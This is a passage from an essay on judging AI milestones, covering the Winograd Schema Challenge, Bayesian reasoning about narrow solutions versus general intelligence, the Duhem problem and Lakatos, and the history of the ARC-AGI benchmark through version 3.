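Some of the test's sentences broke its rules and allowed a narrow solution. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word patterns would solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and "it" is easy to identify because people repair roofs, not trees. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so the flawed sentences can't explain the models' 90 per cent.

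One version of the challenge took its 145 scored questions from schemas that nobody had released. In June 2019 a system scored 89 per cent on it, against about 96 per cent for people. That result weakens the complaint that the models had already seen the examples, at least for that system.

The best evidence that the solution was narrow came from variants of the challenge. Elazar and colleagues changed the task's form, training and scoring to remove what they thought were unfair advantages, and the performance of existing models dropped significantly. Other researchers asked models to choose the correct explanation for answers they had got right, and the models often couldn't. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers wanted, but did not adequately test common sense. They attribute this to their own earlier assumption that a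 machine would have to resolve pronouns the way people seem to. They also doubt that any test made of many small examples of one simple task would be adequate.

This is a good example of a legitimate revision. Two of the test's original authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the paper. They said what they had expected, cited evidence about what went wrong, and became more doubtful of a whole class of tests, including some that might have supported their own views.

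The evidence is stronger for some systems than for others, though. Elazar and colleagues tested models with special training for the task, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 had no such training and scored 88.3 per cent. Hofstadter had predicted clever tricks for one narrow problem, which fairly describes some of the fine-tuned systems but not GPT-3, because nobody built it to resolve pronouns. The case against GPT-3 rested mainly on the nonsensical answers that it and similar models gave to other questions. That argument was sound at the time, but it was about the models of 2022 and earlier, and using it against a later system requires running the checks again.

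The paper is less convincing when it says that ChatGPT's abilities, "even if consistent", don't prove that artificially intelligent agents exist. This is strictly true, because no single ability proves it. But the earlier models lacked consistency, so a system that had it should count as some evidence.

### When one system passes everything

The narrow-solution defence is strongest when a different system passes each milestone. Astral Codex Ten mentions AlphaGeometry, which can invent proofs but only for particular kinds of question, and AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Deep Blue played chess, and none of the three systems could do what the others did. A skeptic can correctly say that each used its own special method, and can identify that method.

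The defence is harder to sustain when one system resolves pronouns, writes poetry, translates and passes exams. The skeptic has to believe that it uses a separate trick for each task, although nobody programmed those tricks. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) describe it as surprising that systems trained to predict the next word did well on tests designed for humans. They also suggest that people hesitate to call Deep Blue intelligent more because it could do only one thing than because it used brute force, and a chatbot can do many things.

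Passing many tasks makes it less plausible that a system uses a separate trick for each, but how much less depends on whether the tasks are really unrelated. Twenty multiple-choice exams may share one weakness, such as old papers in the training text, and in that case twenty passes are little more evidence of general ability than one. The skeptic can look for a shared shortcut by setting new questions in several subjects at once. If the scores hold up, saying that the system has a trick that works on everything is not very different from saying that it has a general ability.

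Hofstadter, for example, changed his mind as the successes piled up. *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI* excerpts a June 2023 interview in which he says he had thought it would be hundreds of years before machines came anywhere near the human mind. Then machines started reaching goals that had seemed unreachable, and he lists Deep Blue's victory, Go programs, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions and poetry. He still thought the systems of 2023 made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but said they might be "very soon". He wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea.

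He once said "so what?" to Deep Blue, and he now lists it among the things that upset his beliefs. The two reactions are compatible, but the list mixes different cases. Deep Blue and the Go programs were separate systems that played only games, and their solutions are still narrow. Only the items about language could belong to a single system, and they should be given most of the weight.

His reaction to the method is more unusual. He was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He called himself naive and wondered whether the human mind is less complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, whereas he had more or less decided that Deep Blue was not thinking. Readers who commented on the transcript pointed out that a model of this kind adds each word it produces to its input and runs again, so there is a loop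 after all. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a method, in either direction, should first check that they have described it correctly.

### People take shortcuts too

People have many of the same faults they find in machines. Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, which is what someone does on a given occasion, from *competence*, which is what they are capable of. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to machines. Someone who understands arithmetic will still get sums wrong when tired or rushed, and we don't conclude that they can't add. A machine can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question, such as a limit on how it receives the problem. Firestone advises putting people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them.

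The distinction between performance and competence can also count against a machine, as with Deep Blue, whose performance suggested far more competence than it had. But when a system fails on a close variant of a test, a judge should ask whether the variant exposed a missing ability or interfered with one the system has. Giving people the same variant is a simple way to find out.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often hold machines to an idealized human standard, comparing what a machine actually does with what people do at their best or like to think they do. The Winograd Schema Challenge had this problem. Its designers expected people to score close to 100 per cent, and said that no AI could claim human-level ability without doing the same. But people tested on about half of the standard set scored 92.1 per cent, and another study reported 86.5 per cent on the whole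 set, without describing how it got the figure. By the designers' standard, the people tested would also fall short of human-level ability. The 90.1 per cent that a machine reached in 2019 was much closer to the reported human scores than to the expected one.

People don't always resolve pronouns by common sense either. Kocijan and colleagues quote the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Hillary Clinton, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers follow the sentence structure and take "her" to mean Clinton, although Bush was much more likely to worship Thatcher when a linguist made up the example. Davis misread a newspaper-style sentence about a novelist who found letters to his great-great-grandmother. He took "his" to mean the nineteenth-century letter-writer, which was close to impossible, and noticed the mistake only when he read further.

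Pothos and Widdows extend the point to brute force. They argue that evolution optimized brains over hundreds of millions of years, so human intelligence also comes from brute force, at least in how people became able to solve problems, if not in how they solve them. They conclude that it shouldn't matter how a system produces intelligent behaviour. This goes too far if it means that nobody should look at how a system works. From Deep Blue's chips and hand-made patterns, people could correctly infer that it wouldn't be able to do anything except play chess. No method is disqualifying in itself, but a system's method is evidence about what it can do.

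Anyone who disqualifies a machine because of a flaw must therefore check whether people have the same flaw. If they don't, the objection stands. For example, a person who can work out what "it" refers to in the trophy sentence can also pack a suitcase, so a machine that can do only the first is different in a real way. If people do have the flaw, it can't show that the machine lacks something people have, though it may show that the test was a poor one for everybody. Students can cram for a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject, and failing only some of them for it would not fix the exam.

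The rule also applies to requests for explanations, which several researchers wanted to add to the Winograd test. People usually pick the right noun before they notice that the pronoun was ambiguous, so their explanations come afterwards and may not describe how they chose it. Researchers can fairly ask a machine to explain its answer, but they should then collect explanations from people too and mark both sets without knowing which is which.

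## Working out how far belief should move

Someone who finds that an AI passed a milestone with a narrow solution has good reason to be less impressed than they had expected to be. It is harder to say how much less, but anyone who can put rough numbers on their beliefs can work it out with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. For an AI milestone these numbers are guesses, and a dishonest person can choose them to suit a conclusion, but some reactions to a pass are wrong on almost any reasonable guess.

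### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a hypothesis is a quarter as probable as its opposite, the odds on it are 1 to 4 and its probability is 1 in 5. To take account of an observation, multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

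The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. This is lower than the test's 90 per cent detection rate because there are four healthy patients for every sick one, and 30 per cent of the healthy patients also test positive.

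How far belief should move after a system passes a milestone depends as much on how often a system *without* general intelligence would pass as on how often a general system would. The first rate depends mostly on whether the milestone has a narrow solution. People can easily make the same mistake here by reasoning only that a general system would pass and this system has passed.

### One pass, worked through

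Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is general and a 20 per cent chance that the milestone has a narrow solution, and treats the two as independent. A general system would pass 90 per cent of the time. A system that isn't general would pass 80 per cent of the time if there is a narrow solution and 1 per cent of the time if there isn't. The table shows what these probabilities imply for 10,000 imaginary cases.

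| Situation | Cases | Chance of passing | Cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, narrow solution exists | 200 | 0.90 | 180 |
| General, no narrow solution | 800 | 0.90 | 720 |
| Not general, narrow solution exists | 1,800 | 0.80 | 1,440 |
| Not general, no narrow solution | 7,200 | 0.01 | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,412 |

The system passes, which happens in 2,412 cases. Of these, 900 involve a general system, so the judge's belief in generality should rise from 0.10 to about 0.37. A narrow solution exists in 1,620 of them, so belief that one exists should rise from 0.20 to about 0.67. The odds form gives the same result for generality. Systems that aren't general pass 16.8 per cent of the time overall, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.168, or about 5.4, and odds of 1 to 9 become about 0.6 to 1.

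The judge's belief in generality and belief that there was an easier way both went up. The judge is right to say "I now suspect that there was an easier way to do this than I thought", and most people accused of shifting the goalposts say something similar. But the judge would be wrong to say this and leave the belief in generality at 0.10, because the same evidence also supports generality.

Someone who had ruled out narrow solutions would expect a system that isn't general to pass only 1 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and their belief in generality has to rise from 0.10 to about 0.91. Many people were in this position about chess because, as *The AI Progress Paradox* explains, the only known chess players were people, who have general intelligence, so it seemed that a computer would have to master "thinking" to play. Someone who was completely certain of this can't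 use Bayes' rule to conclude later that the solution was narrow, since odds of zero multiplied by any ratio are still zero. They have to admit that the certainty was a mistake before they can say "it turned out to be a matter of search".

Inspecting how the system passed changes the numbers again. If the judge establishes that a narrow solution exists, only the 1,620 cases remain, 180 of them general, and belief in generality falls back to 0.11. If the judge establishes that there is none, belief rises to 0.91. Belief can therefore return almost to its starting value after a pass, but only if the judge finds the narrow solution. Someone who merely assumes there was one should stay at 0.37. If inspection shows that the system can do nothing else, as with Deep Blue, belief that the system itself is general should drop to practically zero.

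### A follow-up test

If the judge can't inspect the method, they can give the system a related test. Suppose that general systems pass it 90 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent, and that the trick that may have worked on the milestone doesn't help. Of the 2,412 remaining cases, about 961 pass, and 810 of those are general, so a pass raises belief in generality from 0.37 to about 0.84. The other 1,451 fail, and only 90 of them are general, so a failure lowers belief to about 0.06.

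That is lower than the 0.10 the judge started with. A skeptic who says after a pass "I want to see it do something related" can therefore end up more skeptical than before the milestone was passed, without making an error. But the skeptic has to raise their belief to 0.84 if the system succeeds.

Passing several tests is weaker evidence of generality if the tests share a weakness. Suppose a system passes three milestones like the one in the table. By the same arithmetic, belief in generality should rise from 0.10 to about 0.94 if any narrow solutions to them would be unrelated, but only to about 0.44 if a single narrow solution would work for all three.

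Weak evidence adds up too. Scientific American lists feats that passed without much alarm, including a top-decile score on a simulated bar exam and correct answers to PhD-level questions. Someone may reasonably think such a feat is only 1.2 times as probable if AI is close to general intelligence as if it is not, and ignore it. But ten unrelated feats of that strength have a combined ratio of about 6, which raises a belief of 0.10 to 0.41. A person who ignored each feat and is still at 0.10 has failed to count their combined effect.

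### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

The two possible outcomes of the follow-up test average out. The judge expects a pass with a probability of 0.40, which would lead to 0.84, and a failure with a probability of 0.60, which would lead to 0.06. Weighted by how probable they are, these come to 0.37, the belief the judge held before the test. This is no accident of the numbers. Before the follow-up there were 900 general cases among 2,412, and the test only sorts them into two piles. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

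P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is the best-known popular account of this. Its main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of guilt, and also a good one, because witches take care to seem virtuous. They treated fear in prison as a sign of guilt, and lack of fear too. Someone following a single trial would have seen only one branch of each argument, and it might have sounded plausible. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

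The rule allows a person to predict which *direction* their belief will probably move in. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly surer, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they will become much less sure. The judge in the example was in a similar position before the milestone, with a 76 per cent chance of seeing a failure, which would have lowered belief in generality to about 0.01, and a 24 per cent chance of seeing a pass. A skeptic should therefore expect to see AI systems fail most of the time, and should grow slightly more skeptical when they do. Because the skeptic expected these failures, even a long run of them is weak evidence, and one surprise can outweigh it.

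A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, comes close to breaking the rule. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The post calls the low score "clear evidence" that leading models have far less than human-level general intelligence, but adds that a score at human level or higher wouldn't be evidence that they have it. If "evidence" means the same thing both times, these claims are inconsistent, because if a failure lowers the probability of general intelligence, a pass must raise it. The two changes may be very unequal. If systems with general intelligence pass 99 per cent of the time and others pass half the time, a failure lowers a probability of 0.10 to 0.002, while a pass raises it only to 0.18. A pass would be almost no evidence only if systems without general intelligence also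 passed almost every time, and anyone who believed that should have been very surprised by a score of 3 per cent.

The author may only have meant that a pass wouldn't be *proof*, which is fair. But gus1365199 recounts that leading models took about a year to approach human level on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who had treated the earlier failure as evidence should then have moved their belief somewhat in the other direction.

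The psychologist Steven Pinker was more careful. In *Will future deep learning models...*, he doubted that each larger GPT model would avoid the blunders critics had found in the one before, but wrote that even if it did, that wouldn't show GPT was approaching AGI. Because he said so beforehand, nobody can accuse him of reinterpreting the result later. But it also means the blunders can't have been much of an argument that GPT was far from AGI. If avoiding them would tell us almost nothing about how close GPT is to AGI, then making them tells us almost nothing either, unless he expected GPT to avoid them.

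Carlsmith argues that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability for something will later be *x* times as high. If you are at 1 per cent, for example, you shouldn't think it more likely than not that you will one day be above 2 per cent. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Anyone who gives that estimate has to be at least 99 per cent sure that they will never raise it to 10 per cent, whatever AI systems do in the meantime. Some people may be that sure, but many who give very low numbers would probably hesitate to bet on it at those odds. The limit applies just as strictly to someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that AGI is imminent, or that it will end in disaster.

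### Which assumption was wrong?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They derive predictions from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction logically implies only that at least one of these is false. Philosophers call this the *Duhem problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it from science to all claims to knowledge.

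A skeptic who is surprised by a pass has a Duhem problem. They expected failure because they assumed both that the system isn't general and that the task has no narrow solution. When the system passes, at least one of these assumptions is almost certainly false, and the skeptic would rather give up the one about narrow solutions. In the worked example, the probability that the system isn't general falls from 0.90 to 0.63, and the probability that there is no narrow solution falls from 0.80 to 0.33. So the skeptic is right to blame mainly the assumption about narrow solutions, but should also become less confident that the system isn't general.

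The blame can be far more lopsided than this. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) analyses an example from astronomy. Pierre-Simon Laplace announced that Newton's theory explained a slow speeding-up of the Moon, and astronomers took this as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the same observations contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated the contradiction as a minor embarrassment, kept Newton's theory, and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Philosophers had used episodes like this as evidence that scientists are dogmatic.

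Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.90 and the assumption about the Earth 0.60. After the unexpected observation of the Moon, the rule puts Newton's theory at just under 0.90 and the assumption at 0.003. Dorling shows that the assumption's lower starting probability is not the main reason it fell so much further. If the astronomer begins with Newton's theory at 0.60 and the assumption at 0.90, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.07. Newton's theory kept most of its probability because nearly all of the serious rival theories also failed to predict the Moon's motion. By Dorling's estimate, only about 2 per cent of the belief that astronomers gave to the rivals went to theories that would have produced such an effect.

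AI skeptics don't have this protection. The rival to "the system isn't general" is "the system is general", which predicts a pass very well. The skeptics' position is closer to Dorling's contrasting case, Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Other theories had predicted that living standards would rise, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory even though Marxists could explain it by saying, for instance, that workers had turned out to be more powerful than Marx assumed.

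A skeptic could justifiably keep the same belief after some milestones are passed. One example is multiplying twenty-digit numbers in a second, which most people can't do and general intelligence doesn't help with much. If general intelligence makes a pass no more probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should not change, however impressive the feat looks. But a skeptic who named the task because they thought it needed general intelligence can't argue that general intelligence doesn't help without taking back that reason.

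The philosopher Michael Strevens separates two effects that Dorling's calculation combines. He works out how much belief in a hypothesis should fall merely because the bundle containing it is false, leaving aside whether its rivals explain the observation. With the skeptic's 0.90 and 0.80, this puts "not general" at 0.64, almost the same as the full calculation. With Dorling's figures for the Moon, it puts Newton's theory at 0.78 instead of 0.90, because it ignores the rivals' trouble explaining the observation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two treatments and prefers Dorling's. The choice hardly matters for AI milestones, because under either treatment, the skeptic keeps most of the original belief but loses a sizeable part of it.

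### What a run of surprises shows

The judge's probability of 0.20 for a narrow solution is partly an estimate of the judge's own reliability. It amounts to expecting to be wrong about one time in five when judging that a task needs general intelligence, and that can be checked against the judge's track record.

Suppose the judge holds the 0.20 about as firmly as if it came from five earlier tests, one of which had a narrow solution. If the next three tests all turn out to have narrow solutions, the record becomes four out of eight, and the judge's probability for the test after that should be 0.50. If the next ten all do, it should be eleven out of fifteen, or 0.73.

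As a result, a pass on the eleventh test now raises belief in generality from 0.10 to only about 0.15, when it would once have raised it to 0.37. So a person who has been wrong ten times is entitled to be less impressed the eleventh time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends some goalpost shifting on much the same ground. But the same person should also give less weight to a failure, which now lowers belief from 0.10 to 0.026, when it would once have lowered it to 0.013. And they should now expect a pass, with a probability of 0.62.

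People rarely discuss this last consequence, although it is easy to check. A critic who has learned that feats of this kind don't need general intelligence will expect machines to perform the next one. A critic who explains away ten passes on those grounds and then announces that the eleventh task is beyond any current system has not applied that lesson to the forecast.

The record should include every test the judge ever named, even those machines haven't passed, because the tests already passed are the most likely to have had narrow solutions. If the judge named fifty tests and machines have passed ten of them with narrow solutions, the figure of one in five looks about right so far, though more may be passed that way later. Only narrow solutions that somebody has found should count in full. If the judge merely presumed that each pass was a trick, the record of "surprises" depends on the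 belief it is supposed to inform.

gus1365199 calls the abilities that people once thought sufficient "false summits", and describes each ARC-AGI release as built for the next summit, which is probably false as well. A designer who says this in advance has put the chance of a narrow solution high. They can then greet a pass calmly without breaking any promise, but they can't also present low scores as a strong argument that AI lacks general intelligence.

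### Numbers chosen after the fact

The calculation depends on where the numbers come from, and it is easy to pick them after the result is known. The table shows how strongly one should believe a system is general after it passes, for different starting beliefs.

| Chance of a narrow solution | Started at 0.01 | Started at 0.10 | Started at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
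| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

A skeptic who wants to stay near 0.10 need only claim to have thought all along that a narrow solution was almost certain. An enthusiast can claim to have started at 0.50. The arithmetic rules out neither claim, so a determined person could defend nearly any reaction this way. To guard against this, Dorling asked historians to enter their best guesses regardless of whether these made the scientists look rational, and to trust only results that survive reasonable changes to the guesses. The rise in belief survives, since it appears in every cell of the table.

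Probabilities invented after the fact often conflict with what the person predicted beforehand. Someone who really gave a narrow solution a probability of 0.90 should have given the system about a 0.74 chance of passing. If they are on record as saying that it would fail, they didn't hold the 0.90 estimate at the time.

The guesses can also start from evidence. A comment on the LessWrong post *Moving Goalposts* quotes a description of a 2003 program, part of an undergraduate project, that beat the average human score on some IQ tests with only about 960 lines of code. It recognised a few common types of question and guessed at the rest. Another commenter argues that good benchmarks and AI training both need answers that a machine can check, so the tasks people choose for benchmarks tend to be the easiest to automate. Both are reasons to start with a probability well above zero that any test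 with simple marking has a narrow solution. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes a related proposal that doesn't use probabilities, in which scientists also grade supporting assumptions by how well they have stood up to tests. The assumption that there is no narrow solution would then earn little credit until someone had tried hard to find one.

Others doubt that single probabilities are the right tool. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available about AI catastrophe, but points out that analysts have other ways to handle uncertainty. Similarly, a person who can't choose between starting probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 can update both and report the range. In the example, the pass raises them to 0.22 and 0.70. That range is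 wide, but a critic who still says 0.05 after the pass is outside it.

People can avoid choosing numbers to fit the result by writing them down before the test. Besides their current belief, they need only three: the chance that the system will pass, what they will believe if it does, and what they will believe if it doesn't. They don't need Bayes' rule to produce these numbers, and anyone can check them, because the two later beliefs, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, should average to the current one. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is general and a 25 per cent chance that it will pass, and says that a pass would move them to 12 per cent and a failure to 1 per cent. Those two beliefs average to less than 4 per cent, not 10. Either a pass would raise the critic's belief more than they say, or a failure would lower it less, or they think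 a pass is more likely than they say, or their current belief is below 10 per cent.

Carlsmith caught an error of his own in this way. His report had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together these implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92 per cent confident that things would be fine. He realised that he wouldn't be, and concluded that 5 per cent had been too low.

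## Testing the milestone that replaces the old one

People who decide a milestone meant less than they expected usually propose a harder one. If they do this after every pass, they may be learning from each result, or they may be making sure no machine can ever satisfy them. A judge can often tell which by examining the new milestone.

### Epicycles and Neptune

Astronomers were right to change a supporting assumption when the Moon's motion contradicted Newton's theory, so a single such change doesn't discredit a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a whole series of changes together and called the series a research programme. A programme is *progressive* if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if its changes only explain away failures. A change is *ad hoc* if it accommodates a contrary result but has no new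 testable consequence.

gus1365199 illustrates the distinction with two episodes from astronomy. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, explained the planets' irregular paths by adding epicycles, which are small circles on top of the main ones. The additions fitted the observations but predicted nothing new. (Historians doubt that astronomers piled up epicycles this freely, but the contrast doesn't depend on it.) Newton's followers had trouble with Uranus, which kept straying from its predicted path. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

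Both groups saved a theory by adding something to the sky, but the Newtonians also told everyone where to look, so observers could have proved them wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculation Galle used, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. He was wrong, but he wasn't dodging the evidence, because anyone with a telescope could check. A judge can therefore ask whether a revision has testable consequences as soon as someone makes it, though finding out whether those consequences are true takes longer.

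In debates about AI, gus1365199 would call critics degenerating if they add a new denial after each success to protect the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent. Progressive critics have a positive account of the ability, and they use it to build a new test and make new predictions. "Machines can't do X" is a prediction, but it carries little risk if the critic chose X because today's machines fail at it. Predicting Neptune's position would likewise have been much less impressive if Galle had already seen the planet. A critic makes a riskier prediction by saying which kind of system will eventually do X, or what else that system will be able to do.

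The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that these standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that has been degenerating for years may still recover. Ancient astronomers dismissed the idea that the Earth moves, and Copernicus revived it many centuries later. Lakatos set no limit, and he accepted that it can be reasonable to stay with a degenerating programme as long as one admits its poor record. Feyerabend's objection applies equally to AI. A skeptic can say after ten failed milestones that the next one will be different, and so can an enthusiast after ten missed forecasts. Lakatos's standards can't make either of them give up, though they do require both to admit those failures.

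### What to ask of a replacement

Because Lakatos's theory can't settle when a person should give up, it is more useful to ask five questions about each new milestone as it appears.

1. Did the person state it before anyone tried the next system on it? Otherwise they can pick whatever that system happens to get wrong.
2. Does it follow from a positive account of the ability? The account should explain why the old milestone had a narrow solution and why the new one shouldn't have the same one. "Whatever machines can't do yet" isn't an account.
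3. Can ordinary people pass it? If most people would fail, a machine's failure can't show that it lacks something people have.
4. Could a machine pass it, and could anyone tell? Jefferson's demand for a sonnet that came from felt emotion fails here.
5. Does the person admit what the old milestone failed to show, and what they got wrong about it?

A milestone can fail one of these tests and still be worth having. For example, someone may want to know whether AI can do original physics, even though ordinary people can't. But if they used to ask whether AI had ordinary human intelligence, they have changed the question and should say so.

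### What Chollet said in 2019

The AI researcher François Chollet has publicly replaced his own milestone twice, so his ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test case for these questions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its existing knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone shows little about intelligence, because developers can raise it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet offers this as a definition that people can use to build tests, not as the one true definition.

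Chollet's definition of intelligence gives him an unusual answer to the AI effect. People have to learn chess, but a chess program gets its skill from its programmers, and Chollet thinks critics of the AI effect mistake the programmers' intelligence for the program's. He concludes that the only task that demonstrates intelligence is acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. So if a machine learned a broad range of new skills as efficiently as people do, he couldn't dismiss it the way he dismisses a chess program.

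His test was a set of 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, for example by sliding a shape until it touches another. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the exact output for a new grid in at most three tries. The puzzles involve no language and rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a small number or a symmetrical shape.

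Chollet also said a machine that solved the puzzles as well as people do could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally need human-level reasoning. He expected its scope to be close to that of human cognition. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might fail just as earlier hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts. He pointed out that nobody had shown that scores on the puzzles predict anything outside the test, and that the 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to let a program cheat. He thought pass-or-fail marking was too crude, and suggested letting the solver interact with a task and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. He also suggested testing AI systems on unfamiliar variants of video games.

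These passages matter because the puzzles' later versions follow several of them closely.

### Versions 1 and 2

In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the benchmark and offers prizes for solving it. Its paper on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the solving times and most of the competition scores in this table.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
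|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few examples | Same format, with several rules or steps to combine | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| People | About 30 seconds a task | About 300 seconds a task | Most games take a few minutes |
| Early score | About 20% (2020 competition) | About 3% (o3, 2025) | 0.26% (best leading model at launch) |
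| Later scores | 53.5% (2024 competition), then 75–88% (o3 preview) | 24% (2025 competition), later close to human level | 7.8%, 30.16%, then 62.7% or 99.9% |

Large language models that answered straight away did badly on version 1 for years, even as they grew. OpenAI's o3 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In late 2024, an early version of it scored roughly 75 to 88 per cent, according to the background notes to Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* Chollet accepted that this was a real advance, but said that o3 wasn't AGI and that early tests suggested it would score below 30 per cent on the forthcoming version 2, where a smart person could get over 95 per cent without training. The released version of o3 later scored about 3 per cent on version 2.

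Chollet's forecast is the closest case here to the prediction of Neptune, because he gave a number in advance and it could have been wrong. However, he had already seen some evidence for it in early tests.

The reason for version 2 was less specific. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the grid format and said that progress called for finer measurement at higher levels of complexity. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the aim more clearly as testing compositional generalization, the ability to combine known rules in new ways. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24 per cent on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). By March 2026, though, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called both versions effectively saturated, largely because of software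 that people had built around the models.

Version 1 turned out to have a narrow solution, as Chollet had feared. The winner of the 2020 competition searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model trained from scratch on ARC data in a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76 per cent of the public tasks, roughly the o3 preview's score, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The same approach managed only about 17 per cent on version 2, so Chollet's team had removed much of what the shortcut relied on.

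Low scores on version 2 are also hard to interpret. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13 per cent on version 2's public tasks using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. That is higher than o3's 3 per cent, which was on a different set of tasks, but the program is obviously not more general than o3.

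ARC Prize has admitted another fault in the first two versions of its benchmark. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that leading reasoning models probably got past both versions partly by training on very similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. In 2019 Chollet had said that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, so version 1 failed by his own standard.

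The evidence for this is thin. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC, and in its reasoning it called the number 3 "green", which is the color ARC assigns to it. The model had evidently seen ARC data before. But the public puzzles have been on the internet since 2019, so its knowledge of the color code doesn't show that anyone trained it on millions of imitations. ARC Prize has admitted a problem that it hasn't quite proved, which is an unusual error in these disputes.

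The paper also credits the first two versions with signalling the arrival of AI reasoning and of useful coding agents. Both claims can be true, since o3 may have passed by reasoning in 2024 and later models by training on imitations. But the more the later scores came from such training, the less they tracked progress in reasoning.

*PotARCin* (2026) keeps version 1 instead of replacing it, and tests whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications. This is another close-variant check, and it can show what the existing scores meant, which a harder test can't.

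### Version 3

In version 3, the solver plays a small game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells without being told the rules or the goal. It can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has at least six levels of increasing difficulty. The designers required each game to use several mechanics and avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

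Parts of the design fix faults that Chollet had listed in 2019. To limit overlap, the team checked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. To rule out luck, they had random players take up to a million steps and required that these players beat no level after the introductory one. The games are interactive, and a player's score depends on how much experience it needs. Chollet had suggested both features seven years earlier, so he can't have invented the new format to explain away o3.

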